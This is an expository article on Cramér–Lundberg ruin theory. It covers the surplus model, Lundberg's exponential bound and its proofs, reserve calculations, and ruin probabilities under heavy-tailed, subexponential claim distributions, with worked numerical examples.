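# Cramér–Lundberg ruin theory and ruin under heavy-tailed losses

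## An insurer's surplus and the probability of ruin

Ruin theory is the branch of insurance mathematics that studies the probability that an insurer will run out of money. The insurer begins with a reserve, collects premiums at a steady rate, and pays claims whose times and sizes it cannot foresee. Ruin occurs when the reserve first falls below zero. The probability that this ever happens depends on the size of the starting reserve and, heavily, on how often very large claims occur. If they are rare enough, each extra unit of starting reserve cuts the probability by roughly the same factor, and ruin usually follows a run of claims that are somewhat larger or more frequent than expected. If very large claims are more common, extra reserve reduces the probability far less, and ruin usually follows a single enormous claim.

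In his 1903 doctoral thesis, the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg described an insurer's total claims by what is now called a compound Poisson process. Englund and Martin-Löf, in *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, date his study of the ruin probability itself to a work of 1926, though textbooks often date the whole subject to the thesis. Few colleagues could follow him, because he wrote mostly in Swedish and in his own notation, and there was not yet a general theory of random processes. Harald Cramér, a Stockholm mathematician who also worked as an actuary, published a review of Lundberg's work in 1926. The actuary O. Lundberg, in the obituary *Harald Cramer*, doubted that anyone would have understood the work correctly without that review. Cramér went on to publish a survey in 1930 and a complete mathematical theory of ruin probabilities in 1955.

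### The surplus model

Write U(t) for the insurer's surplus at time t, u for the surplus at the start, c for the premium income per unit of time, N(t) for the number of claims up to time t, and X₁, X₂, … for their sizes. Then

U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t)).

On a graph, the surplus rises in a straight line of slope c between claims and drops vertically by the size of each claim when it arrives.

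The model assumes that premiums flow in continuously at a constant rate. Real premiums come in instalments, but with many policies the instalments arrive almost continuously. Cosgaya Arrieta (2024), in *The Pollaczeck-Khinchine Formula with a Recursive Approach to Estimating Ruin Probabilities*, calls this a good approximation because the insurer has some control over what it charges.

Claims arrive as a Poisson process with constant rate λ. In a very short interval of length h, the probability of one claim is about λh and the probability of two or more is negligible. These probabilities do not depend on earlier claims. The waiting times between claims are therefore independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ, and a claim is no more likely to arrive in the next moment after a long gap than after a short one.

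*Notes on risk theory* (Martin-Löf and Sköllermo, 2011) gives a good reason to expect this pattern. It starts from a large number of separate policies, each with a small probability p of producing a claim in the year, and replaces each policy's yes-or-no outcome with a Poisson count that has the same chance of being zero. The outcome and the count differ only when the count is two or more, which has a probability of about p²/2. For 10,000 policies with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, the probability of any difference is about 0.005 at most, so the Poisson total almost always equals the true number of claims.

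The claim sizes are positive, independent of one another and of the arrival times, and identically distributed with mean μ. The model does not otherwise restrict their distribution, and most of the theory's interesting results come from varying it.

None of these assumptions is quite true of a real insurer. Lemvig (2023), in *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance*, points out that policyholders differ from one another and change company, that many kinds of claim are seasonal, and that some, such as flood claims, may grow more frequent over the years. Chen (2026), in *M8 Ruin Models*, notes that the model also omits expenses, interest on the surplus, delays in payment and reinsurance. The most worrying assumption is probably that claims are independent, since one storm can damage a thousand insured houses on the same night. Rolski (2010), in *Some Problems in the Theory of Risk*, partly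 repairs this by allowing a "claim" to mean the whole bill for a single event, such as a windstorm. That restores independence between claims but makes their sizes far more variable.

### Ruin, and what the word leaves out

The ruin probability ψ(u) is the chance that the surplus U(t) is ever negative, given an initial surplus of u. The finite-time ruin probability ψ(u, t) is the chance that this happens by time t. A larger initial surplus lowers both probabilities, and a longer horizon raises ψ(u, t) towards ψ(u).

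The probability of ruin within a fixed period seems the more practical measure, because no insurer lasts forever and regulators typically ask for solvency over a fixed period with a high probability (Chen uses 99% as an example). The probability of ruin over unlimited time, ψ(u), is still used because it is much easier to handle mathematically and because, as Chen notes, it is an upper bound on the fixed-period probability. A reserve that makes ψ(u) small therefore keeps the probability of ruin at least as small over any fixed period.

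Rolski treats u as the amount a company is willing to risk in one branch of its business, and ruin as the point at which it must take some drastic action there, not as bankruptcy. The model leaves out owners who put in new capital and regulators who step in while the surplus is still positive. It also counts any shortfall as ruin, even one that the next week's premiums would cover. Researchers have relaxed this last assumption with "Parisian" ruin, which occurs only if the surplus stays negative for long enough. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) cites several recent papers on Parisian ruin, and work on paying dividends while keeping the ruin probability small.

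In the model, a profitable insurer's surplus tends to grow without limit, but as Lemvig remarks, most shareholders would rather have some of it paid out. If the insurer pays out everything above some level b as dividends, the surplus never exceeds b. Every year then carries at least a fixed positive chance that claims exceed b plus that year's premiums. Such a year eventually arrives, so ruin is certain however profitable the business is. A value of ψ(u) below one therefore describes an insurer that lets its profits accumulate.

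### The net profit condition

On average, λ claims arrive per unit of time and each costs μ, so the insurer expects to pay λμ per unit of time. The lecture slides *Risk theory and premium principles* give the expected surplus at time t as u + (c − λμ)t. The net profit condition is c > λμ. Actuaries usually write the premium as c = (1 + θ)λμ, where the safety loading θ is the fraction by which premium income exceeds expected claims. The ratio of expected claims to premium income is ρ = λμ/c = 1/(1 + θ), so the net profit condition holds exactly when θ > 0, or equivalently when ρ < 1.

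If premiums fall short of expected claims, ruin is certain for any starting surplus. By the law of large numbers, total claims divided by elapsed time converge to λμ, so in the long run the surplus falls at an average rate close to λμ − c and eventually drops below every level.

If an insurer charges exactly the fair price, c = λμ, ruin is certain, even though the expected surplus stays at u for ever. Chance fluctuations accumulate, and no upward drift carries the surplus away from zero. Rolski states a general theorem that a random walk whose steps average zero swings arbitrarily far in both directions, unless every step is zero. However large u is, one of the downward swings eventually exceeds it. Besides paying for profits and expenses, the safety loading keeps ruin from being certain. With any positive loading, ψ(u) is below one for every u and tends to zero as u grows.

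Some claim distributions have an infinite mean, and ruin is then certain whatever the premium. Take claims whose chance of exceeding x is (1 + x)^(−α), a form of the Pareto distribution. Their mean is 1/(α − 1) when α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. To see why an infinite mean makes ruin certain, suppose the insurer paid only the part of each claim below a cap K. The capped claims have a finite mean that grows without limit as K rises, so for any premium, a high enough cap makes expected payments exceed income. Ruin is then certain even with capped claims, and the true claims are at least as large. When α = 1, the capped mean is the natural logarithm of 1 + K, which reaches 10 only when K is about 22,000. An insurer with one such claim and a premium of 10 per unit of time could look profitable for a long while, because claims large enough to reveal the problem are rare.

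### Ruin as the highest point of a random walk

The surplus only rises between claims, so it can fall below zero only when a claim occurs. Checking the surplus just after each claim is therefore enough to detect ruin. This reduces a problem in continuous time to one about a sequence of steps.

Let T₁, T₂, … be the waiting times before successive claims. The insurer collects premiums of cTₙ during the n-th wait and then pays the claim Xₙ, so its net loss is Yₙ = Xₙ − cTₙ. The running total Sₙ = Y₁ + … + Yₙ is a random walk, meaning a sum of independent steps with a common distribution. The surplus after the n-th claim is u − Sₙ, so ruin has happened by then if any of S₁, …, Sₙ exceeds u.

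Suppose that u = 3 and c = 1.2, and that the first three claims are 1.5, 4 and 1.4, after waits of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The walk's steps are −0.9, 3.4 and 0.8, which take it to −0.9, 2.5 and 3.3. The surplus after each claim is 3.9, 0.5 and −0.3. Ruin therefore occurs at the third claim, the smallest of the three, when the walk first passes 3.

Now let M be the highest point the walk ever reaches, counting its start at zero. Then

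ψ(u) = P(M > u).

The average step is μ − c/λ, which is negative under the net profit condition, so the walk drifts to minus infinity and M is finite. Since M does not depend on u, its distribution gives the ruin probability for every starting surplus. Ruin within a time limit is harder to express this way, because the number of claims in a fixed period is random. M also has the same distribution as the long-run waiting time of a customer in a single-server queue, with claims as the service times. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo write that such links, discovered between the 1960s and the 1980s, allowed more intuitive arguments to replace some heavy analytical machinery.

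The ruin probability ψ(u) is the tail of M, meaning the probability that M exceeds u, as a function of u. Exact formulas for it exist for only a few claim distributions, as *Ruin probability for the quota share model with phase-type distributed claims* (2023) notes, and much of the theory consists of bounds and of approximations for large u. These depend on how the tail of M relates to the tail of a single claim.

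### Light tails, heavy tails and the standard example

The moment generating function, m(s) = E[e^(sX)], distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed claim distributions. It is the average of e^(sX) over all possible claims X. For positive s, e^(sX) grows exponentially with the size of the claim, so m(s) is finite only if large claims are rare enough to offset that growth. A distribution is light-tailed if m(s) is finite for some positive s, and heavy-tailed if m(s) is infinite for every positive s.

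On a graph of the probability that a claim exceeds x, with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponentially distributed claims give a straight line sloping downwards. A light-tailed distribution has a curve that stays below some downward-sloping straight line, but a heavy-tailed distribution has no such bound. The Pareto curve, for example, flattens as x grows and eventually lies above every such line.

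Heavy-tailed losses occur in ordinary lines of insurance. In *Subexponential Distributions*, Goldie and Klüppelberg give fire, windstorm and flood insurance as examples where a few claims are enormous compared with the average, and Rolski adds motor liability.

In an example used here for both light and heavy tails, an insurer receives one claim per unit of time on average (λ = 1), the mean claim is 1, and the premium rate is 1.2. The safety loading θ is therefore 0.2, ρ is 5/6, and the insurer expects to gain 0.2 per unit of time. In the light-tailed version, claims are exponential, so they exceed x with probability e^(−x). In the heavy-tailed version, they exceed x with probability (1 + x/2)^(−3), which is a Pareto tail with α = 3, rescaled so that the mean is again 1.

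| Claim size x | Chance of a larger claim, light version | Chance of a larger claim, heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 3.4 |
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 43 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 216 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 1,331 |

The heavy version has fewer claims above 1 than the light version, and its variance is 3 rather than 1. The two versions differ much more in how often they produce very large claims. A claim of 20 wipes out the expected profit of 100 units of time. Larger claims than that occur about once in 1,331 units of time in the heavy version and practically never in the light one. Claims that pass 20 also exceed it by an average of 11 in the heavy version, compared with 1 in the light version, where claims are exponential and the average excess is the same as the mean of a new claim.

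In the light version, m(s) = 1/(1 − s) for s below 1, and we can use this function to find the adjustment coefficient, the exponential rate at which ψ(u) falls. In the heavy version, m(s) is infinite for every positive s because e^(sx) outgrows any power of x, so no such rate exists. The heavy claims are subexponential, which roughly means that when a sum of them is very large, it is almost always because its largest term is very large.

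Rolski shows that in this model the probability that the walk ever rises above its starting point is exactly ρ, whatever the shape of the claim distribution. An insurer that starts with no surplus (u = 0) is therefore ruined with probability 5/6 in both versions. The shape of the tail affects the probability of ruin only when the initial surplus is positive.

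## The adjustment coefficient and Lundberg's exponential bound

For light-tailed claims, the ruin probability ψ(u) falls at least exponentially as the starting surplus u grows. The adjustment coefficient R usually gives the rate, with each extra unit of surplus multiplying the probability by roughly e^(−R). Grandell (1991), in *Finite Time Ruin Probabilities and Martingales*, credits the main results about R to Lundberg's work of 1926 and a 1930 paper by Cramér. Their arguments were not fully rigorous by later standards, and the proof given here is newer and shorter.

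### The equation for R

R is the positive solution of

λ(m(r) − 1) = cr,

where λ is the claim rate, c is the premium rate and m(r) = E[e^(rX)] is the moment generating function of a claim.

A graph of the two sides against r shows why there is at most one such solution. The right side is a straight line through the origin with slope c. The left side is a curve through the origin, where its slope is λμ, the expected claims per unit of time. The net profit condition makes c larger than λμ, so the curve lies below the line for small positive r. The curve is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as r increases, because the second derivative of m(r) is E[X²e^(rX)], which is positive. If the curve meets the line again, it must be steeper than the line at that point, so it stays above the line for all larger r.

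In the light version of the standard example (one claim per unit of time, exponential claims with mean 1, premium 1.2), the curve is r/(1 − r), which increases to infinity as r approaches 1. It meets the line 1.2r where 1/(1 − r) = 1.2, so R = 1/6.

The adjustment coefficient R is also the positive solution of E[e^(RY)] = 1, where Y = X − cT is one step in the random walk of net losses, a claim minus the premiums collected while waiting for it. For small positive r, the average of e^(rY) is below 1 because the steps are negative on average. As r increases, the largest claims contribute more to this average, and at r = R they bring it back up to 1.

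Solving the equation by algebra can produce invalid roots. In an example from Chen, claims arrive at rate 3, the premium rate is 1, and each claim is equally likely to come from an exponential distribution with mean 1/3 or one with mean 1/7. The equation reduces to r(r − 1)(r − 6) = 0. But m(r) is infinite for r ≥ 3, so the root r = 6 is invalid and R = 1. For most claim distributions the equation does not factorise neatly, and R has to be found numerically.

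Heavy-tailed claims, such as Pareto or lognormal ones, have no R, because the curve does not exist to the right of the origin.

A few light-tailed distributions also lack an R, because m(r) is finite only up to some value of r, and the curve is still below the line there. Suppose claims exceed x with probability e^(−x)/(1 + x)² and arrive on average once per unit of time. Their mean is about 0.40. The curve reaches a height of exactly 1 at r = 1 and is infinite beyond it, while the line has height c at r = 1. They meet only if c is at most 1, which means a safety loading of at most about 148%. An insurer with a higher loading has no adjustment coefficient, even though the higher loading makes it safer. Grandell calls this case "rather pathological" and excludes it by assumption.

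### Proof of Lundberg's inequality

Lundberg's inequality is ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru) for every starting surplus u. The proof, which Grandell attributes to Gerber (1973), uses the quantity e^(−RU(t)), where U(t) is the surplus at time t. This quantity is close to zero when the surplus is large and exceeds 1 when the surplus is negative.

Start with a general r and work out the expected value of e^(−rU(t)). Premiums received by time t multiply it by e^(−rct), and each claim X multiplies it by e^(rX). The claims are independent, so n of them contribute an expected factor of m(r)ⁿ. Averaging over the Poisson number of claims turns this into e^(λt(m(r) − 1)). Altogether,

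E[e^(−rU(t))] = e^(−ru) · e^(t·g(r)), where g(r) = λ(m(r) − 1) − cr.

The proof needs a finite exponential moment at this step. With the heavy claims of the standard example, the expected value is infinite for every positive r and t, so the proof cannot begin. Tzaninis and Bozikas (2026), in *A characterization of ruin-inducing probability measures in a renewal risk model*, also attribute the classical method's exclusion of heavy tails to its reliance on moment generating functions.

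The function g(r) is the height of the curve above the line, and the two meet at r = R. So g(R) = 0, and the expected value of e^(−RU(t)) stays at e^(−Ru) for all t. The same calculation works from any later moment, because future claims do not depend on past ones. Whatever the surplus has done so far, the expected future value of e^(−RU) equals its present value. A process with this property is called a martingale, the standard mathematical model of a fair game. Here e^(−RU) usually shrinks as the surplus drifts upwards, but an occasional large claim raises it enough to make up for the shrinkage.

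Next, stop the process at ruin or at a fixed time t, whichever comes first. A theorem on martingales, the optional stopping theorem, guarantees that the expected value at the stopping time is still e^(−Ru). Roughly, a player cannot turn a fair game into a favourable one by choosing when to leave, provided that there is a fixed deadline and the choice uses only what has already happened. Writing τ for the time of ruin, we can split the expected value into outcomes with ruin by time t and outcomes without it:

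e^(−Ru) = E[e^(−RU(τ)); τ ≤ t] + E[e^(−RU(t)); τ > t].

The part without ruin cannot be negative, so the part with ruin is at most e^(−Ru). The surplus is below zero at the time of ruin τ, so e^(−RU(τ)) is greater than 1, and the part with ruin is at least ψ(u, t), the probability of ruin by time t. Therefore ψ(u, t) ≤ e^(−Ru) for every t. Letting t tend to infinity gives ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru).

The argument also works for any positive r at which g(r) is negative. The process then decreases on average instead of staying constant, so ψ(u) ≤ e^(−ru). *Decision-Centric Large Deviations for Data-Driven Capital Buffers in Ruin Models* (2026) gives this more general form of the bound for random walks with E[e^(rY)] ≤ 1. It covers the light-tailed example above, in which R does not exist when c > 1. In that case g(1) = 1 − c is negative, so ψ(u) ≤ e^(−u).

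Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, proves the inequality without martingales, by induction on the number of claims. Suppose that the probability of ruin within n claims is at most e^(−Ru) for every u. The surplus just after the first claim is u − Y. If it is negative, the probability of ruin is 1, which is less than e^(−R(u − Y)). Otherwise, the probability of ruin within the next n claims is at most e^(−R(u − Y)) by assumption. The probability of ruin within n + 1 claims is therefore at most the average of e^(−R(u − Y)), which equals e^(−Ru) because E[e^(RY)] = 1. The same reasoning proves the base case, n = 1.

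### The exact probability for exponential claims

Lundberg's inequality gives away very little. As t grows, the part of the average without ruin tends to zero, because e^(−RU(t)) is at most 1 before ruin and the surplus of an insurer that is never ruined tends to infinity. What remains is an exact formula. If D is the deficit at ruin, meaning how far below zero the surplus lies at that moment, then

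ψ(u) = e^(−Ru) / E[e^(RD) | ruin].

The bound therefore exceeds the true ruin probability only because it treats the deficit at ruin as zero. If the surplus moved continuously, it would equal zero at the moment of ruin and the bound would be exact.

For most claim distributions the deficit is hard to work with, but exponential claims have no memory. Given that a claim is larger than the surplus available to pay it, the excess has the same distribution as a new claim. In the standard example, D is therefore exponential with mean 1 whatever the starting surplus, and E[e^(D/6)] = 1/(1 − 1/6) = 6/5. Dividing by this gives

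ψ(u) = (5/6)e^(−u/6).

For exponential claims with any mean μ and any loading θ, the same steps give R = θ/((1 + θ)μ) and ψ(u) = e^(−Ru)/(1 + θ).

| Starting surplus u | Exact ruin probability | Lundberg's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.189 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 0.00020 | 0.00024 |
| 100 | 0.000000048 | 0.000000058 |

The bound is 1.2 times the exact value in every row. This error matters little when the probability ranges over seven orders of magnitude, and Chen notes that actuaries often use e^(−Ru) as an approximation as well as a bound.

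### The Cramér–Lundberg asymptotic

The inequality alone leaves open whether ψ(u) might fall faster than e^(−Ru). Cramér's sharper result rules this out. If R exists and the derivative m′(R) is finite, then

ψ(u) ~ Ce^(−Ru), with C = (c − λμ)/(λm′(R) − c).

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as u grows. On the graph that defines R, the numerator of C is the slope of the line minus the slope of the curve at the origin, and the denominator is the slope of the curve minus the slope of the line where they meet again. In the standard example, m′(1/6) = 1.44, so C = 0.2/0.24 = 5/6, which agrees with the exact formula.

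Grandell remarks that martingales are very good at proving inequalities, while limits like this one seem to need other methods. The usual proof, which Lemvig sets out apart from two final checks left as exercises, starts from an equation that ψ(u) satisfies. Consider the first time that the surplus drops below its starting level u, and let y be the size of the drop below u. The density of y is k(y) = (λ/c)P(X > y). If y is more than u, the insurer is ruined. If not, the business in effect starts again with surplus u − y. So

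ψ(u) = ∫_u^∞ k(y) dy + ∫_0^u ψ(u − y)k(y) dy.

This has the form of a renewal equation, which describes events separated by independent random gaps, with k as the density of a gap. The standard renewal theorem requires that density to integrate to 1, but k integrates to λμ/c = ρ < 1 because the surplus may never drop below its starting level.

Multiplying the equation by e^(Ru) fixes this. The new unknown is Z(u) = e^(Ru)ψ(u), and the new density is e^(Ry)k(y), whose integral is λ(m(R) − 1)/(cR), which equals 1 by the definition of R. If points are placed along a line, starting at zero, with gaps drawn from the new density, the average number of points per unit of length far from the start approaches one divided by the mean gap. Z(u) is a sum of contributions from the points below u, so it converges too. Its limit is the integral of e^(Ru)∫_u^∞ k(y) dy over all positive u, divided by the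 mean gap, and this equals C. In the standard example the first integral is 1 and the mean gap is 6/5, which again gives 5/6.

With exponential claims the asymptotic formula is exact from u = 0. Chen's example with two kinds of claim shows how quickly it can become accurate when it is not exact. There, R = 1 and C = 24/35, and the full solution is

ψ(u) = (24/35)e^(−u) + (1/35)e^(−6u).

The discarded root, 6, is the decay rate of a second term that quickly becomes negligible. The asymptotic formula is 4% too low at u = 0 but only 0.03% too low at u = 1.

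### How loading and spread affect R

Raising the safety loading makes the line steeper, so it meets the curve further to the right and R increases. For exponential claims with mean 1, R is 0.09 at a loading of 10%, 0.17 at 20% and 0.33 at 50%. It never reaches 1, the rate at which the claim tail falls, because however high the premium is, a single claim can exceed u before much premium has come in.

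The claim rate λ has no effect on R if the loading stays the same. Substituting c = (1 + θ)λμ into the equation for R and dividing by λ gives m(r) = 1 + (1 + θ)μr, which does not contain λ. Doubling both the number of policies and the premium income makes claims and premiums arrive twice as fast, but does not change the probability of eventual ruin. Grandell extends this result to a business that grows or shrinks over time. If premiums stay proportional to the changing claim rate, measuring time by the expected number of claims instead of by the calendar recovers the original model, with the same ψ(u).

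The spread of claim sizes matters a great deal. For positive x, e^x is greater than 1 + x + x²/2, so m(R) is greater than 1 + μR + E[X²]R²/2. Since m(R) also equals 1 + (1 + θ)μR, it follows that

R < 2θμ/E[X²].

E[X²] is the variance plus μ², so for a fixed mean, more variable claims lower this ceiling. The table compares three claim distributions, each with mean 1, at a loading of 20%. In the mixed case, 90% of claims are exponential with mean 0.5 and 10% are exponential with mean 5.5. The last column gives the surplus at which Lundberg's bound equals 1%.

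| Claims | E[X²] | Ceiling on R | R | Surplus for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.354 | 13.0 |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 27.6 |
| Mixed | 6.5 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 98.9 |

The ceiling is the adjustment coefficient of a Brownian motion (a continuous random path with normally distributed changes) that has the same average growth and variance as the surplus. Replacing the surplus with this simpler process works tolerably when the loading is small, but it always overstates R. At u = 50 in the standard example, it gives a ruin probability of 0.000045, less than a quarter of the true value. A worse problem is that the ceiling can look reasonable even when no R exists. For the heavy version of the standard example, it is 0.1.

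De Vylder's approximation is much more accurate. It replaces the surplus process with one that has exponential claims and matches its first three moments instead of two, then applies the exact ruin formula for exponential claims. For the mixed claims at a surplus of 27.6, it gives a ruin probability of 0.209, compared with the exact value of 0.208.

If no claim can exceed some limit K, R also has a lower bound. Chen shows that R is greater than ln(1 + θ)/K. An insurer can create such a limit by buying excess of loss reinsurance, under which another company pays the part of each claim above K. Even heavy-tailed claims then have an adjustment coefficient. The bound can be far below the true R, though. If a reinsurer pays the part of each claim above 50 in the heavy version of the standard example, and we ignore the small cost of the cover, the bound is 0.0037 and R is about 0.071.

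### The reserve rule

An insurer that wants a ruin probability of at most δ can set Lundberg's bound equal to δ and solve for the surplus:

u = ln(1/δ)/R.

In the standard example this gives a reserve of 27.6 for δ = 1%, 41.4 for 0.1% and 82.9 for one in a million. Every tenfold reduction in the ruin probability requires another ln(10)/R = 13.8, which equals the expected profit over 69 units of time. Because the reserve grows only logarithmically in 1/δ, light-tailed risks are fairly comfortable to insure. The exact formula for exponential claims gives a reserve 1.1 smaller, whatever the value of δ.

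Under this rule, an insurer that charges higher premiums can hold less capital. With exponential claims and δ = 1%, the reserve is 50.7 at a loading of 10%, 27.6 at 20% and 13.8 at 50%. When the loading is small, R is nearly proportional to it, so halving the loading roughly doubles the reserve.

### When ruin comes and how deep it goes

Lundberg's bound covers all future time and does not show when ruin is likely. Exact probabilities over a limited period are complicated even for exponential claims, where the formula in Privault's *Processes with Jumps* is an integral of two infinite series. Grandell quotes exact values for the standard example with u = 10, where the probability of eventual ruin is 0.157. The probability is 0.024 for ruin by time 10 and 0.018 for ruin after time 100, so roughly three quarters of the probability of eventual ruin falls between those two times.

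The martingale proof can also bound the probability of ruin by time t if r is larger than R, giving ψ(u, t) ≤ e^(−ru + t·g(r)). The factor e^(t·g(r)) is then greater than 1, but for short periods the reduction in e^(−ru) more than offsets it. For u = 10 and t = 10, the best choice is r = 0.33, which lowers the bound from 0.189 to 0.097. Grandell lowers it to 0.081 by using the known deficit for exponential claims. This is still more than three times the exact value, and Grandell calls such bounds "rather crude".

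The same method shows that if ruin occurs from a large starting surplus u, it typically occurs at a time close to u/g′(R), where g′(R) is the average speed at which the surplus falls on its way to ruin. In the standard example g′(R) = 0.24, so an insurer that starts with 50 and is eventually ruined typically lasts about 208 units of time.

The bound also does not give the size of the deficit at ruin. When R exists, the distribution of this deficit approaches a fixed limit as the starting surplus u increases, and *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (Aurzada and Buck, 2019) gives that limit. More forgiving definitions of ruin, such as those that allow the surplus to be negative for a while, therefore multiply the ruin probability by a constant for large u and leave R unchanged.

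That constant can be close to 1. In one of Aurzada and Buck's examples, each time the surplus falls below zero, an investor appears with fixed probability p and pays until the surplus is back at zero. With the standard example's figures and p = 1/2, the ruin probability falls by only a seventh, because a rescued insurer restarts with no surplus and will probably need rescuing again.

### If the model is wrong

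Since R sits in an exponent, moderate errors in the inputs can change the ruin probability a lot. Suppose an insurer assumes the standard example and holds capital of 27.6 to keep the ruin probability below 1%, but the mean claim is really 1.09 instead of 1. The loading is then 10% instead of 20%, R is 1/12 instead of 1/6, and the true ruin probability is 9%. With capital fixed, halving R always turns a bound of δ into the square root of δ, for example from one in a million to one in a thousand, so the bound rises by the largest factor for the insurers that look safest.

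Estimating the mean correctly is not enough either. If claims really follow the mixed distribution in the table above, with the same mean of 1, the insurer with a reserve of 27.6 has a ruin probability of 21%. Most of the difference comes from the one claim in ten drawn from the distribution with mean 5.5, and a short claims history might contain only a few of these. An insurer that estimates R from past claims also has to allow for the chance that its sample understates the risk.

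One response is to guard against every model within some distance of the preferred one. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) gives a numerical example for the Brownian approximation over a limited period. The approximation greatly underestimates the ruin probability, while the worst case among nearby models overestimates it but has the right order of magnitude. Keeping the worst-case probability below 1% takes a reserve of about 200, roughly three times what the Brownian model alone would require.

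The inequality can also fail because the model's structure is wrong, even when the ruin probability falls exponentially. If the claim rate fluctuates at random and premiums do not follow it, Grandell expects bounds with an exponent slightly smaller than R and a constant in front, which may become infinite as the exponent approaches R. *Insurance risk models in a heterogeneous time-dependent population* (2026) gives an example of failure in a Brownian model of an insured population through which an infection spreads. The ruin probability decays exponentially at a definite rate, but for some parameter values it exceeds the corresponding Lundberg bound, so an insurer that measured the rate correctly and applied the reserve rule could still hold too little.

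## Subexponential claims and their ruin formula

Lundberg's inequality and Cramér's limit both depend on the adjustment coefficient R, which does not exist for heavy-tailed claims. For almost every heavy-tailed distribution that insurers use, the ruin probability ψ(u) is instead close to a fixed multiple of the integrated tail when the starting surplus u is large. For Pareto claims, the integrated tail falls only as a power of u. The approximation for ψ(u) requires subexponentiality, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail.

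### Four classes of heavy tail

A claim X has tail F̄(x) = P(X > x) and distribution function F(x) = 1 − F̄(x). Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013) show in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* that F is heavy-tailed exactly when F̄ has no exponentially decaying upper bound.

A heavy tail can fall very unevenly. Suppose a claim has size 2ⁿ with probability 3/4ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The tail lies between 1/x² and 4/x² for x above 1, so it is heavy, but at each power of 2 it drops to a quarter of its previous height.

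Long-tailed distributions have no such drops far out. Their ratio F̄(x + y)/F̄(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every fixed y, so a claim that exceeds a very large x almost certainly exceeds x + y as well. In the heavy version of the standard example, where F̄(x) = (1 + x/2)^(−3), a claim above 1,000 has a 97% chance of exceeding 1,010. With exponential claims of mean 1, a claim above any level x has a 0.005% chance of exceeding x + 10.

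A claim distribution is subexponential if the probability that the sum of two independent claims exceeds x, divided by the probability F̄(x) that one claim does, tends to 2 as x grows. It is regularly varying if F̄(tx)/F̄(x) tends to t^(−α) for every positive t, where α is a fixed number. These tails are power laws, possibly multiplied by a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm. The heavy-tailed standard example has α = 3, so doubling a large x divides the tail by about 8.

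Each class in the table contains the one below it.

| Class | Requirement as x grows | Example that fails the next requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | F̄(x) has no exponential bound | Claims that are powers of 2, as above |
| Long-tailed | F̄(x + y)/F̄(x) → 1 | A tail made of exponential pieces, each flatter and far longer than the last |
| Subexponential | P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) → 2 | Lognormal claims |
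| Regularly varying | F̄(tx)/F̄(x) → t^(−α) | None (Pareto claims belong here) |

The second example, which Foss and colleagues build on an idea of Pitman's, is not subexponential because its tail is close to exponential over very long stretches. They call heavy-tailed distributions that are not subexponential "distinctly pathological", and no standard model of insurance claims is one of them.

### Two definitions of subexponentiality

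Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent claims with the same distribution. The distribution is subexponential if, as x grows,

(a) P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → n,

or, equivalently, if

(b) P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) / P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x) → 1.

The first version is convenient for calculation. The second has a plainer meaning: a large sum is about as likely as a large maximum.

The proof that they are equivalent, which Goldie and Klüppelberg credit to Embrechts and Goldie, takes only a few lines. The maximum is at most x when all n claims are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. Therefore

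P(max(X₁, …, Xₙ) > x) = 1 − F(x)ⁿ = F̄(x)(1 + F(x) + … + F(x)ⁿ⁻¹).

As x grows, F(x) tends to 1 and the bracket tends to n, so the maximum is about n times as likely as a single claim to exceed x. The ratio in (b) is therefore approximately the ratio in (a) divided by n, and it tends to 1 exactly when the ratio in (a) tends to n.

Chistyakov proved in 1964 that if (a) holds for two claims (n = 2), it holds for every n. Embrechts and Goldie later showed that it is enough for (a) to hold for at least one n above 1.

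Because claims are positive, their sum exceeds x whenever the largest claim does. The sum can also exceed x when every claim is below x, but (b) requires the probability of this to become negligible, as x grows, compared with the probability that the largest claim exceeds x. If two subexponential claims total more than a large x, each has a probability of about one half of exceeding x by itself.

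The ratio in (a) cannot converge to a limit below n, because the sum is at least as likely as the maximum to exceed x. Foss and colleagues prove the much harder result that, for any heavy-tailed claims, the ratio for two claims keeps returning close to 2 as x grows, though it may also keep moving away. The subexponential distributions are therefore exactly the heavy-tailed ones for which this ratio converges.

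### Pareto claims pass and exponential claims fail

To test the heavy standard example, split the event X₁ + X₂ > x according to whether a claim is at most x/2. If the sum exceeds x, the two claims cannot both be at most x/2. So

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = 2P(X₁ ≤ x/2, X₁ + X₂ > x) + P(X₁ > x/2)P(X₂ > x/2).

Dividing the last term by F̄(x) gives F̄(x/2)²/F̄(x). Halving x multiplies this Pareto tail by at most 8, so the quotient is at most 8F̄(x/2). This bound tends to zero, so for large x, two claims above x/2 are far less likely than one claim above x.

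The other term, divided by F̄(x), is

2∫_0^(x/2) [F̄(x − y)/F̄(x)] dF(y),

where y is the size of the smaller claim. For each fixed y the fraction in the bracket tends to 1, because the distribution is long-tailed. It is also never more than 8, because x − y is at least x/2. A standard result, the dominated convergence theorem, then allows the limit to be taken inside the integral. The integral tends to 1 and the whole expression to 2, as subexponentiality requires. Goldie and Klüppelberg give the same argument for every regularly varying tail.

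For two independent exponential claims with mean 1, the probability that their sum exceeds x is (1 + x)e^(−x). The probability that a single claim exceeds x is e^(−x), so the ratio of the two is 1 + x, which grows without limit. For any y between 0 and x, the density of the first claim at y times the probability that the second exceeds x − y is e^(−y) · e^(−(x−y)) = e^(−x). Every way of dividing x between the claims therefore contributes equally, and the range of possible divisions grows with x.

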